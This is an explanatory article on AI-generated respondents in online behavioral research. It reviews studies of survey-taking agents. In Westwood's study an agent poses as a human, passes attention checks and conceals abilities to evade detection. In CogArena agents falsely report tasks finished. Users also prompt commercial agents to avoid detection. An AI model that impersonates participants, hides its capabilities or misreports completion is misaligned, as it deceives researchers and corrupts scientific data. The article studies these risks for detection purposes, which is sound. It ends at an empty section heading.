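# Can peer review and online participant pools survive mass AI-generated studies and respondents?

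## How do behavioral scientists gather and vet evidence?

Behavioral science studies how people think, judge and act, and covers psychology and parts of economics, political science, sociology and marketing. Much of its evidence comes from experiments and surveys. Over the past two decades, researchers have moved a large share of these online, where strangers take part for a few dollars. *Too Good to Be True* (Webb and Tangney, 2022) cites an estimate that in 2015 up to 45% of articles in the top behavioral and social science journals included at least one study that used a single website, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

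Two filters protect this literature. Platforms and researchers try to check that participants are real people who read the questions, and journals send manuscripts to other scientists for peer review. Both filters developed when faking a thoughtful participant or a competent manuscript took a lot of time. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made both kinds of faking much faster.

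### One experiment, from question to article

In a small study of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it, a psychologist might ask 500 Americans how tall Mount Everest is. A computer randomly assigns half of them to see a low number first and the other half to see a high one. If the two groups' average guesses differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the psychologist concludes that the anchor had an effect.

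An ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board, first reviews the plan, mainly for risk and consent. Its rulings can make data checks harder. Webb and Tangney were studying suicidal thoughts, so their board barred them from collecting identifying information, and they could not use internet addresses to check participants' locations. The psychologist may also file a preregistration, a public, time-stamped plan of the hypotheses and analysis. Many researchers file theirs on the OSF website, which will keep that service even as it phases out project file storage for lack of money, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*. The registry preserves the plan's date and content but does not assess its quality.

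The psychologist next recruits from a participant pool, a standing group of people whom a platform pays to take part in studies. The psychologist builds the questionnaire in survey software, then tells the platform how many people to find, how long the task lasts and what it pays. Connect, a platform run by the company CloudResearch, emails some of the eligible members and lists the study on a dashboard. CloudResearch says getting 500 participants typically takes one to two hours. At Connect's average rate of $10 an hour, a ten-minute study of that size costs about $830 in pay, or roughly $1,040 with the 25% academic fee. Afterwards the psychologist approves or rejects each submission.

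Neither the platform nor the researcher meets the participants in an online study. The platform vets people when they join, and its software looks for duplicate accounts and foreign connections. Psychologists do the remaining checks themselves. Their standard tool is the attention check, a question with a known right answer that is meant to catch people who are not reading. Webb and Tangney, for instance, hid the line "Select 'Somewhat like me' for this statement" in a personality scale. Researchers also look at completion times and read the free-text answers, then exclude participants who fail these checks. Ideally, they set the exclusion rules in advance, because the choice of whom to exclude can change the result.

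Failing an attention check is weak evidence against a participant. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, cite in-person studies in which 14 to 18% of motivated or supervised participants, and up to 28% of unmotivated ones, failed such checks. They themselves drop only people who fail more than one.

Researchers often first present a result publicly on a conference poster, a one-sheet summary that they stand beside and explain. Conferences generally accept posters based on a short abstract, so the organizers are unlikely to have seen the data or a full account of the method.

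A preprint, a manuscript posted online before peer review, gets a little scrutiny. The Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS, 2026) maintains PsyArXiv, psychology's preprint server, which holds almost 50,000 manuscripts. Until 2025, submissions appeared immediately and moderators looked at them later. Now a trained volunteer must approve each one first, a change SIPS made to keep low-quality, AI-generated work from cluttering the server. Approval takes 24 to 72 hours, and each moderator commits to half an hour every two weeks, which leaves no time to check statistics. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, calls its moderation "a quick screening process" in its *Moderation Policy*. Its moderators check that a submission is a complete work in a field the server covers, but they don't check whether the findings are right.

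Only the journal article goes through peer review proper. An editor rejects some manuscripts outright and sends the others to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who assess the design, analysis and conclusions, working mostly from the manuscript. The Center for Open Science (2026) reported in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* that data were available for only 24% of 600 social and behavioral papers from 2009 to 2018, so nobody outside the team could have rerun the analysis for most of them. Even with the data, a reviewer would struggle to tell whether a given participant was a person.

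In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the study plan and the journal accepts it before anyone collects data. This format remains a minority practice even among reformers. SIPS's own journal, *Collabra: Psychology*, published 132 articles in 2025, of which 10 were Registered Reports.

### Where the participants come from

MTurk shaped this way of working. Amazon opened it in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs such as labeling images, transcribing audio and answering surveys, often for a few cents each. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) treats that figure as old. Cuskley and Sulik compare recruiting there without further vetting to placing a classified ad in a newspaper and hiring the first people who answer. Researchers set the pay, and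 Cuskley and Sulik offered at least $12 an hour. CloudResearch, which sold a filter for MTurk for years, eventually decided that fraud had grown too common to call the site reliable. Amazon closed MTurk permanently on September 30, 2026 (*Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), so a good part of the published evidence about "online participants" describes a site that no longer exists.

Many academics had already moved to first-party panels, whose operators recruit, verify and track their own members. One of these, Connect, has tens of thousands of participants, all adults in the United States. Prolific, a larger rival, had over 245,000 people active within 90 days in April 2026, according to *What's New*, a company bulletin (Osbourne, 2026). The bulletin also lists more than 50 checks, including checks of identity documents, that members go through before they see a study. Prolific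 requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. Average pay in 2023 was just over $15 an hour, according to Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*.

A marketplace sample comes through a broker that pools participants from many suppliers. CloudResearch's version, Prime Panels, reaches tens of millions of people a year, which helps researchers who need a rare group, such as left-handed nurses. But researchers don't control how participants are recruited, and the suppliers decide how to compensate them, so there is no typical hourly rate.

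All of these are opt-in sources, meaning that people volunteer for them. Nobody can volunteer for a probability panel, because its operator draws names or addresses at random from a list and invites those people. Such panels are far smaller, usually with thousands or tens of thousands of members who get a modest sum per questionnaire. They are slower and more expensive to use, but they describe a population more accurately. In 2021, Pew Research Center ran six surveys of about 5,000 American adults each, three from each kind of source, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. It reported the results in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. An anchoring experiment depends less on how well its sample represents the population, because it compares two random halves of the same sample, but both halves still need to consist of people.

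### Careless people, scripts and AI

Researchers have used "bot" loosely for several things. A bogus respondent is anyone or anything that gives insincere answers for pay. The most familiar kind is the careless participant, whom Gallup describes as a real person who does not read the questions properly and gives random, dishonest or inattentive answers. A fraudster lies about identity or location to get into a study, sometimes with several accounts. A scripted bot is a simple program that fills in forms by clicking at random or pasting stock phrases, whatever the question.

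An AI respondent is a software agent, driven by a language model, that completes a study with no person answering. Unlike a script, it composes each reply to fit the wording of the question. An AI-assisted answer is submitted by a human participant who took some or all of it from a chatbot. That person's age, location and rating-scale responses may be genuine even though the written answer is not. A dataset can contain many AI-assisted answers and no AI respondents, so an estimate of "AI use" means little unless readers know which of the two was counted.

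### The bot scare on MTurk

In August 2018, researchers began to worry that bots were contaminating their MTurk data. Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, examined accounts with suspicious locations and attributed the problem to foreign workers who used server farms to hide their locations, not to bots. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran three surveys between 2018 and 2020 and also found no evidence of a "bot epidemic", though they judged 25 to 35% of the data to be of dubious quality.

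Webb and Tangney renewed alarm about online participant pools. Webb, then a doctoral student, had collected 529 responses in 90 minutes and applied six filters in turn. That left 14 people (2.6%), whom she described as the only potentially real participants. Cuskley and Sulik objected to nearly every step.

| Filter | Removed | Left | Cuskley and Sulik's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong age or language | 193 | 336 | Ineligible people are not part of the sample |
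| Failed a quiz on the consent form twice | 136 | 200 | In person, about 25 to 45% also miss such points |
| Did not finish | 60 | 140 | Most had withdrawn, as participants may |
| Failed an attention check | 16 | 124 | In-person failure rates are higher |
| Took under 20 minutes | 47 | 77 | A survey of 45 to 50 minutes at low pay invites rushing |
| Odd answers to open questions | 63 | 14 | No agreed way exists to code human answers to this task |

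The result seems dramatic largely because of the denominator. Fourteen is 10% of the 140 eligible people who finished, and 124 of those 140 had passed every attention check. The case for mass fakery therefore rests on the last two filters, the time limit and the open questions. Cuskley and Sulik are persuasive about the time limit. They put the pay at about $6 for up to 50 minutes, and they think an online survey should take 20 minutes at most. Their argument about the open questions is weaker. They point out that young adults may well write that they will "get married" or "buy a car", but Webb and Tangney had flagged respondents who gave the same string of phrases in the same order. Bored people working alone would be unlikely to do that. The answers look copied, though a person could have copied them as easily as a program.

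The 2.6% figure spread more widely than the evidence for it justified. Webb and Tangney wrote that they were describing one experience, not measuring MTurk as a whole, and the journal's editors reviewed and accepted their article without outside peer review. Cuskley and Sulik point to other work in which about 60% of unfiltered MTurk workers gave acceptable data, which is still a poor rate.

In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) investigated who was behind the bad accounts, running four studies over five years on platforms including MTurk and the respondent marketplace Lucid. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the tests. The team showed MTurk workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which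 Indians call brinjal. Among workers with a record of poor data, 96% gave the Indian names. These workers also said yes more often than no, as people may do when they hope to qualify for more studies. A low anchor reduced their guesses of the height of Mount Everest, as it does with other people. The researchers then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found that the people they spoke to were real. They also found online groups that swap advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale.

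The interviews cannot show what share of accounts was automated, since only a person can attend one. The picture test is better evidence because it did not depend on anyone's willingness to appear on camera. Leib Litman, one of the team, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against these accounts, but Ahler and colleagues had separately reached the same conclusion about bots. The finding should not count against Indian workers in general. When O'Brochta and Parikh surveyed them for *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, only 3% claimed to be in the United States. In the same survey, 26% passed questions meant to detect foreign workers, so such questions let a fair number through. The work of Jaffe and colleagues explains the old "bots" fairly convincingly, but it dates from 2018 to 2023 and cannot show how many AI respondents are at work in 2026.

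### How findings held up before AI

The published record was shaky well before language models could contribute to it. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, mostly with samples large enough that they were unlikely to miss an effect of the reported size. Of these papers, 49% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. The rate was the same for the 58 psychology papers. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical relationship accounted for about 1% of the variation between people rather than 6%.

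A failed replication does not prove the original study wrong, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on which of 13 measures of success was used. Many journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since 2018, so newer papers may do better.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 MTurk experiments from one prominent journal. Fourteen of them (54%) replicated, and effects averaged 45% of the original size, which is close to the record of laboratory experiments. This offers only limited reassurance about the platform, because the team also ran the replications on MTurk, with the original exclusion rules. If bogus respondents had pushed an original result in a consistent direction, they could have pushed the replication the same way.

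## Can an AI agent pass as a human participant?

Most of the suspected bots on MTurk turned out to be people. Since 2025, several research teams have built real bots to test whether the usual checks would catch them. The best-known attempt is described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood published in the journal PNAS in November 2025. His agent got past nearly every check he tried. Later tests had more mixed results, especially on tasks that measure reaction times, and none of them shows an AI respondent remaining undetected in a participant pool.

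### Westwood's agent

The agent has two parts. One reads the questions on a survey page and enters answers at a human pace, and the other, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, decides what to answer. For each run, Westwood's program drew a random persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party, with probabilities based on census estimates. The model received this persona and a record of its earlier answers with every new question, which kept its answers consistent. For example, as an 88-year-old with three children, it reported spending no time at children's sports events, because the children had grown up. Its only other guidance was a general instruction of about 500 words to answer as that person would and to have ordinary human limits.

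Westwood ran each main test 300 times, with a new persona each time. On 20 attention checks from the research literature, the agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked, it never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. Some researchers instead use tasks that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as reciting the Constitution word for word. The agent declined 97.7% of these. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models also answered as humans.

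The 99.8% is the least surprising of these figures, since a language model processes every word of a question. People do worse on such checks, even under supervision. The refusals are more interesting because the agent had to hide something it could do. But Westwood had tuned his instruction on this type of question, and on free-text answers, before keeping it unchanged for the other tests. The 97.7% therefore measures how the agent handles a type of question Westwood had prepared it for, and the agent might do worse on a new type.

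Some of the agent's answers would look odd on close inspection. It got 74.8% of US state capitals right, which Westwood considers too high for a typical respondent, and none of its personas under 30 owned a home. Its answers to related items were also sometimes too inconsistent or too consistent. Psychologists measure this consistency with a statistic called alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and they usually want at least 0.7. The agent's alpha was only 0.49 on Need for Chaos, a scale about wanting to disrupt the social order, because o4-mini never agreed with two of the items. On a scale about enjoying hard thinking, its alpha was 0.99, which is suspiciously high because real people contradict themselves.

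Westwood did not ask a human sample the same questions, so nobody knows how many more of these oddities there are. He claims only that a reasonable researcher would accept each completed survey as plausible, and his evidence mostly supports that. A researcher who received 300 of them at once might still notice oddities.

A larger gap is that Westwood's pass rates don't show whether his agent can operate a survey page. To save time, he generated the answers for his 300 personas by passing the questions straight to the language model, without the part of the agent that operates a web page. He did document an example of a complete run in Qualtrics, a widely used survey program. He also published the code that generates the answers, but sensibly withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. As a result, outsiders can't check how reliably his agent gets through a live survey.

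### Getting through a live survey

Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested this directly with a mock survey. It had a page of text questions, a page of picture questions and a final page where respondents had to state whether they were an AI. The first two pages each contained an attention check, and the second also had a CAPTCHA, a string of characters to type out. The team used three free language models small enough to run on one computer with a 20-gigabyte graphics processor. Each model attempted the survey 200 times, half of them under an instruction to answer everything on a page before moving on. The 600 attempts took about three hours, or 18 seconds each. Most reached the end, and all of those passed both attention checks.

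The agents also did well on the picture questions, even though these models cannot process images, because they read the labels and file names that web developers attach to images. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless ones, the agents still finished the survey, but their performance on the picture questions fell towards the 50% expected from guessing.

Panda and colleagues then tried three models that do process images. Two of them never finished the survey, usually because they failed to plan a valid next step, not because they answered wrongly. The third, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, finished a moderate share of its attempts. Without the labels, it still passed the picture attention check and lost much less accuracy on the other pictures than the text-only models had. The failures are weak evidence about the best current models, which are far more capable than anything that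 fits on one such machine. The successes show that an agent can finish a simple survey without a leading model or much hardware. However, the survey was a mock-up, and no platform was checking who was answering.

Commercial agents are better at operating a browser, but they often won't do the survey. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's agent. They tested each agent on three versions of the survey, with 30 attempts per version. Some prompts simply asked the agent to fill out the survey, some added an opinion about technology, and some told the agent to avoid detection.

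| Agent | Ordinary survey | Survey with a request not to use AI | Survey that blocks pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini declined on the ground that the consent form called for authentic human responses. Claude finished the ordinary survey in 9 of 10 attempts when the user had only supplied an opinion, but in 3 of 10 when the user asked it to avoid detection. The survey also included a question about AI use, and the agents disclosed it in 61 of the 63 surveys they finished.

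Westwood's agent, by contrast, posed as human every time. Users cannot change the instructions a company builds into its commercial product, but Westwood built his own agent around a model and gave it a persona to play. The honesty of the commercial products therefore offers some protection against a lazy participant with a browser extension, but very little against someone willing to write a program. Xu and Malkin acknowledge that even the lazy participant might do better with a longer prompt. They tried only a few short prompts, in February 2026, and these products change quickly.

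### Are reaction-time tasks safer?

In an ordinary survey, an agent can take as long as it needs. Many psychology experiments instead ask people to press a key within a second or two, hundreds of times, and measure differences in response time of a few hundredths of a second. Researchers had some reason to hope that an agent built on a slow language model would fail at these tasks.

*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) warned in February that bots might already be doing such experiments. The team suspected that there were some in a dataset they had collected through Prolific. People's response times typically cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones, and a slow response is often followed by another. The team examined the shape of each participant's response times, how far they departed from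 a bell curve and the correlation between successive trials, and thought some patterns did not look human.

Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, soon challenged this suspicion by reanalyzing the data and comparing them with data from a similar offline task. The comparison is a good test because offline participants are certainly human, so an oddity that also appears in their data does not show that a respondent is a bot. He concluded that the concerns were unfounded. He also argued that nobody would bother to build a bot for one particular task, because it would cost more than it could earn.

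Özüdoğru, Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, called the reanalysis convincing but disputed the argument about effort. They released videos of agents doing three standard tasks: the Stroop task, in which participants name the color of letters that spell a different color; Posner cueing, in which a cue points to the right or the wrong place before a target appears; and a copying task. They made the agents through prompting alone, with no programming of their own. That weakens the argument, which assumes that somebody has to spend days on each bot. But the videos show only that an agent can do the tasks, and an agent can finish an experiment while producing data that no psychologist would mistake for a person's.

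In *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, Huskey, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured whether an AI agent's data look human. In this test, people press a key to report which way an arrow points. Sometimes a signal warns them that the arrow is coming or shows where it will appear, and sometimes neighboring arrows point the other way. The test measures how much a warning speeds people up, how much knowing the location speeds them up, and how much the conflicting arrows slow them down. The agent's scores were 65, 52 and 73 milliseconds, respectively, all within published human norms, and it got 95.8% of trials right.

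The team compared the agent with 796 people who had taken the same version at three university sites. The overall skew of its response times was within the human range. However, its successive response times were too strongly correlated for a human, and they formed two clusters instead of one, because the agent sometimes failed to detect what was on the screen.

The agent matched human norms only after seven versions of the code. The researchers had to work out how the experiment ran, and they studied the agent's data after each attempt before revising the code. A fraudster on Prolific would see only whether the researcher approved or rejected the submission. Huskey and colleagues therefore think that widespread use of such agents on complex reaction-time tasks is unlikely in the near term, though they expect the barrier to fall as the tools improve. The result also comes from a single agent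 on a single test.

In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues gave their agent much less help, on a task that seems well suited to a language model. Participants read a sentence one word at a time, choosing at each step which of two words can come next. The researchers sent the agent a link, told it to behave like a person and let it write its own program for the task. Its average speed and accuracy were close to the human figures, but it slowed down in different places and by different amounts. People slow down at the end of a sentence, and the agent exaggerated this. They also slow down at a particular point in sentences with nested clauses, as a theory of reading predicts, but the agent did not. A statistical classifier trained on both kinds of data separated the agent's sessions from the human ones perfectly. After the researchers told the agent which measures to imitate, the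 classifier still caught 90% of its sessions without flagging any people. However, the classifier had learned from this agent's own data, which a researcher facing an unknown bot wouldn't have.

The broadest evidence comes from *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested four inexpensive models on ten experiments covering memory, risk, foraging, moral dilemmas and other topics. Each model attempted each experiment ten times in an ordinary browser. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed every check for completion. In 191 of the 233 failures, the agent declared the task finished when it wasn't.

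Fernandez and colleagues also looked for patterns that people reliably show. Agents reproduced human preferences well. In the moral dilemmas, they favored saving more lives in every testable session. They did poorly on some basic tasks, and they did not recognize pictures they had seen earlier at better than chance in any of 25 testable sessions. Expected patterns in response times, such as answering easy trials faster than hard ones, appeared in 30 of 217 cases. No people have yet taken these exact versions of the experiments, so part of the gap may come from how the team built them. The moving-dots task was especially unfair because a single screenshot shows no motion.

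The agents in CogArena also took up to ten times as long as people to respond. The researchers had switched off the response deadlines for them, so in a normal study many of these answers would have arrived too late. The agent in the attention test kept up with people, probably because Huskey and colleagues had written code for their experiment in advance and Link's agent could write its own, while the CogArena models examined a new screenshot and chose an action each time. Slowness is a weakness of agents that think through every trial, but it doesn't protect a simple task that a short program can handle once a model has written it.

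### Finishing a survey and living in a panel

Much of the dispute over Westwood's paper is about how far his results generalize. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he and others conflate different achievements. Completing a survey after a person provides the link is much easier for an agent than staying in a managed panel, building a credible history there and taking study after study undetected. Doing this with enough accounts to affect research is harder still. One author works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and PNAS rejected their letter. The distinction is still right, and the evidence that agents can do these three things is very uneven.

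Agents can complete a survey they are given. Westwood published everything except his submission scripts, so Rothschild and colleagues are only partly right to object that nobody can verify his results because he withheld his code. The evidence that agents can complete surveys also no longer depends on his work. Panda and colleagues, who published their code, got small free models through a web survey, and Xu and Malkin did so with products that anyone can buy. The evidence on cognitive experiments is less settled, as agents can do some but fail others.

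All of these results also understate what is possible now, because today's best models are stronger than those in any of the tests. Westwood's o4-mini dates from April 2025. Fernandez and colleagues ran one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, once on each of their ten experiments. It averaged 0.96 out of 1 for completion, against 0.75 for the cheaper models, and 0.66 for reproducing human patterns, against 0.49. One run per experiment is too few to measure the improvement, and the newer model beat the best of the cheaper ones on only four of the ten. Still, it would be unwise to rely on any failure described here lasting long.

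No published test shows an agent remaining undetected in a first-party panel. Westwood never enrolled his agent in one, and he notes that an attacker would have to create accounts and then get selected for studies. The suspicious Prolific dataset came closest to a known case, but its authors now accept that it proves nothing. An agent that succeeded would leave no obvious trace, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that panels are secure. Prolific's detector caught all 125 agent-completed surveys in a test the company funded, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), but recognizing a completed survey is only part of keeping agents out of a panel. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against someone trying to beat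 them. Settling the question would take an experiment in which outsiders, with a platform's permission, try to keep agents enrolled for months while the platform's staff look for them.

The claim about scale has the least support. One machine completed hundreds of surveys in an afternoon, so computing power is clearly not the obstacle. Accounts are harder to get, and agents would be easier to spot in large numbers. For example, several hundred respondents under 30 with no homeowner among them would stand out, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. First-party platforms look for such anomalies across their whole membership. A handful of agents spread over many studies would be much harder to find.

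## How many answers in real studies come from AI?

Published estimates of AI use in online studies range from under 1% to more than 80%, and one team reports both 68% and 1% for the same group of people. Most of these figures can be right at the same time, because they count different things or come from different platforms. A count of AI users includes someone who asks ChatGPT for help with one study in a hundred, even though they did the other 99 themselves. Other counts cover only software agents, only written answers, or everyone who fails a test.

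*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that produced an estimate of 45%. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for software agents and found the lowest rates, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared participants' keystrokes with their finished answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same tests to online respondents, AI agents and people in a room. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had access to participants' ChatGPT histories. The table adds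 results from Xu and Malkin, from Westwood and Samuel Frederick, and from Veselovsky and colleagues, who studied crowd work (small paid tasks done online).

| Source | Platform | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | Participants whose pasting suggested AI, or who admitted using it | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Workers who ever had ChatGPT's help with a study | 68% |
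| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific | Participants who copied or pasted on one page | 45% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk | Workers who probably used AI to summarize a text | 33–46% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven platforms | Participants who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6–41% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific | Participants whose typing did not account for their text | About 9% |
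| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Participants whose pasting suggested AI | 8% |
| Westwood and Frederick | One platform | Responses with suspicious typing or pasting | 4.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Ten platforms | Respondents flagged as software agents | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere |

### What copying and pasting reveals

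Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers clearly came from a chatbot, such as one that included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But the 45% is a poor measure of AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word or save a draft. The team does not report how many of the 45% submitted an AI answer.

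Some descriptions of the figure also claim more than the team counted. The team's own 2025 preprint of the article, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, reports "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", although a box on the next page gives the narrower count. Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences or revolutionize them* presents the figure as an estimate that up to 45% of the team's survey responses are copied and pasted from AI output. The 2026 article is more careful and mentions only copying and pasting.

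The preprint's main study had about 1,000 participants. The team blocked pasting, added two CAPTCHA checkpoints and a background bot score, and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. Of the participants, 4.7% tried to copy or paste, 2.7% had a low bot score, 1.6% followed the hidden instruction and 0.2% got stuck at a checkpoint. Only two of the 16 people who followed the hidden instruction had a low bot score, so these two checks mostly flagged different people. A few participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers. Even so, the results look far less alarming than the pilot's.

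Xu and Malkin show that estimates depend heavily on what counts as evidence of AI use. Across their surveys on Prolific and MTurk, 30.7% of responses involved at least one copy or paste, which they did not consider evidence of AI. They flagged people who had copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once for every open question. On Prolific, 4 of the 50 people who took the basic version (8%) met these criteria. On MTurk, the figure was 83.7%, including people who admitted using AI. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted it, so self-reports alone would have detected no AI use there.

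Asher and colleagues collected keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked by hand whether each flagged person's keystrokes could have produced the submitted text. About 9% of participants had not typed their answers, despite measures to discourage AI use. This is good evidence that the text came from somewhere else, but not necessarily from a chatbot. The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some may have had another person answering for them. The method would also miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

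According to Xu and Malkin, Veselovsky and colleagues used keystrokes and a statistical classifier to estimate that 33 to 46% of MTurk workers had used AI on a summarizing job. This estimate depends heavily on the task. Chatbots summarize quickly and well, and the job is tedious for a person, so the temptation to use AI was unusually strong, and few psychology questionnaires resemble summarizing. Rilla and colleagues cite a later result from the same group, in which up to 24% of workers used AI even after being asked not to.

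Researchers' own impressions are little help in estimating how many answers come from AI. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowd work said they had seen AI-generated ones. The figure is a count of researchers rather than answers, and the sign they mentioned most often was an AI-like writing style. Only nine of them had workers who said, without being asked, that they had used AI.

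### ChatGPT histories matched to study records

Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence, because they could see what participants had asked the chatbot. For an earlier, unrelated project, 767 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada had donated their ChatGPT histories. In July and August 2026 the team invited them to upload their Prolific records. The invitation did not mention the ChatGPT histories, and the consent form said only that the researchers might connect the new data to earlier research records. Of the 767 workers, 425 agreed, and 408 of those had usable records.

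Prolific records show when a worker started and finished each study. The team looked for ChatGPT messages the worker had sent between those times and found some in 1.76% of submissions. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the content that the participant was supposed to provide in those exchanges. Explaining the instructions or polishing an answer the worker had already written did not count. The lead author coded 100 of the submissions by hand, and 88 of those labels matched the model's.

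The records cover 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies, from December 2022 to February 2026. Workers used ChatGPT for 7,100 of them, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), but 68.4% of workers used it at least once. The average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, so even someone who rarely used ChatGPT was likely to have used it at some point. Only 13.5% used it for 2% or more of their submissions.

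The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven over the whole period. Judging from the published totals, even the heaviest users had help with only 5 to 6% of their submissions.

Most of the help was also brief, and in 40% of assisted submissions the worker had just one exchange with ChatGPT. But 53% of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or some other fixed format, which a test based on typing would miss. And 55% included a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference, where a chatbot's answer can't substitute for the participant's. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for the rest. The team also looked through both approved and rejected submissions and confirmed 60 cases of assistance where the instructions had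 banned AI. All 60 workers were paid.

The team detected no increase over more than three years, which is surprising given how much more people use AI now. Workers may have moved to other chatbots. Of the 408 workers, 76.5% used at least one other service more than once a month, and the team did not collect their histories from those services. Still, if they got as much help from other services as from ChatGPT, the rate would be only about 2%. To reach 9%, they would have to get eight times as much help from other services as from ChatGPT, which seems unlikely for people recruited because they used ChatGPT every week.

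A more serious worry is that the donors may not be representative. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original project shared their ChatGPT histories. Someone who regularly used ChatGPT to complete Prolific studies had a good reason to refuse, or to delete some conversations first. Sehgal and colleagues found almost no difference in total ChatGPT use between donors who later shared their Prolific records and those who withheld them. That is some reassurance about who agreed to the second request, but the comparison leaves out people who refused the first and doesn't measure ChatGPT use during studies.

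If the group had contained twice as many heavy users of the same kind, the rate would have risen to about 1.5%. The people who stayed away would have to be far heavier users to change the estimate much. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users pushes the estimate up, because only 63% of workers in a separate survey used it that often. The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low for text-heavy studies, but it is the best available estimate of AI-assisted answers across Prolific's ordinary mix of work. It does not cover anything after February 2026.

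That separate survey reached 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. Most of the sample instead took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers by asking participants how many statements in a short list are true, but not which ones. Some lists also included a statement about using AI on Prolific, and the resulting rise in the average count gives the share for whom it was true. That share was 14.2%, not reliably different from the 11.3% found by asking directly.

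Both figures look too low. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of those have used it on a study, the total should be at least 43%. The donors may have done more studies than most, and many people may have forgotten one exchange from two years ago. Self-reports also differ a lot between surveys. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey in which a third of participants said they had used such tools.

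Counting participants rather than submissions doesn't explain the gap between 1% and the 9% that Asher and colleagues found, because within a single study each participant usually submits only once. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work involved. Sehgal and colleagues found that help was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Asher's flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations above the others, so at least some of the tasks rewarded good answers. A psychologist running a ten-minute set of rating scales can reasonably expect about 1%, while one asking for essays or testing knowledge should plan for several times that.

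### How many respondents are software?

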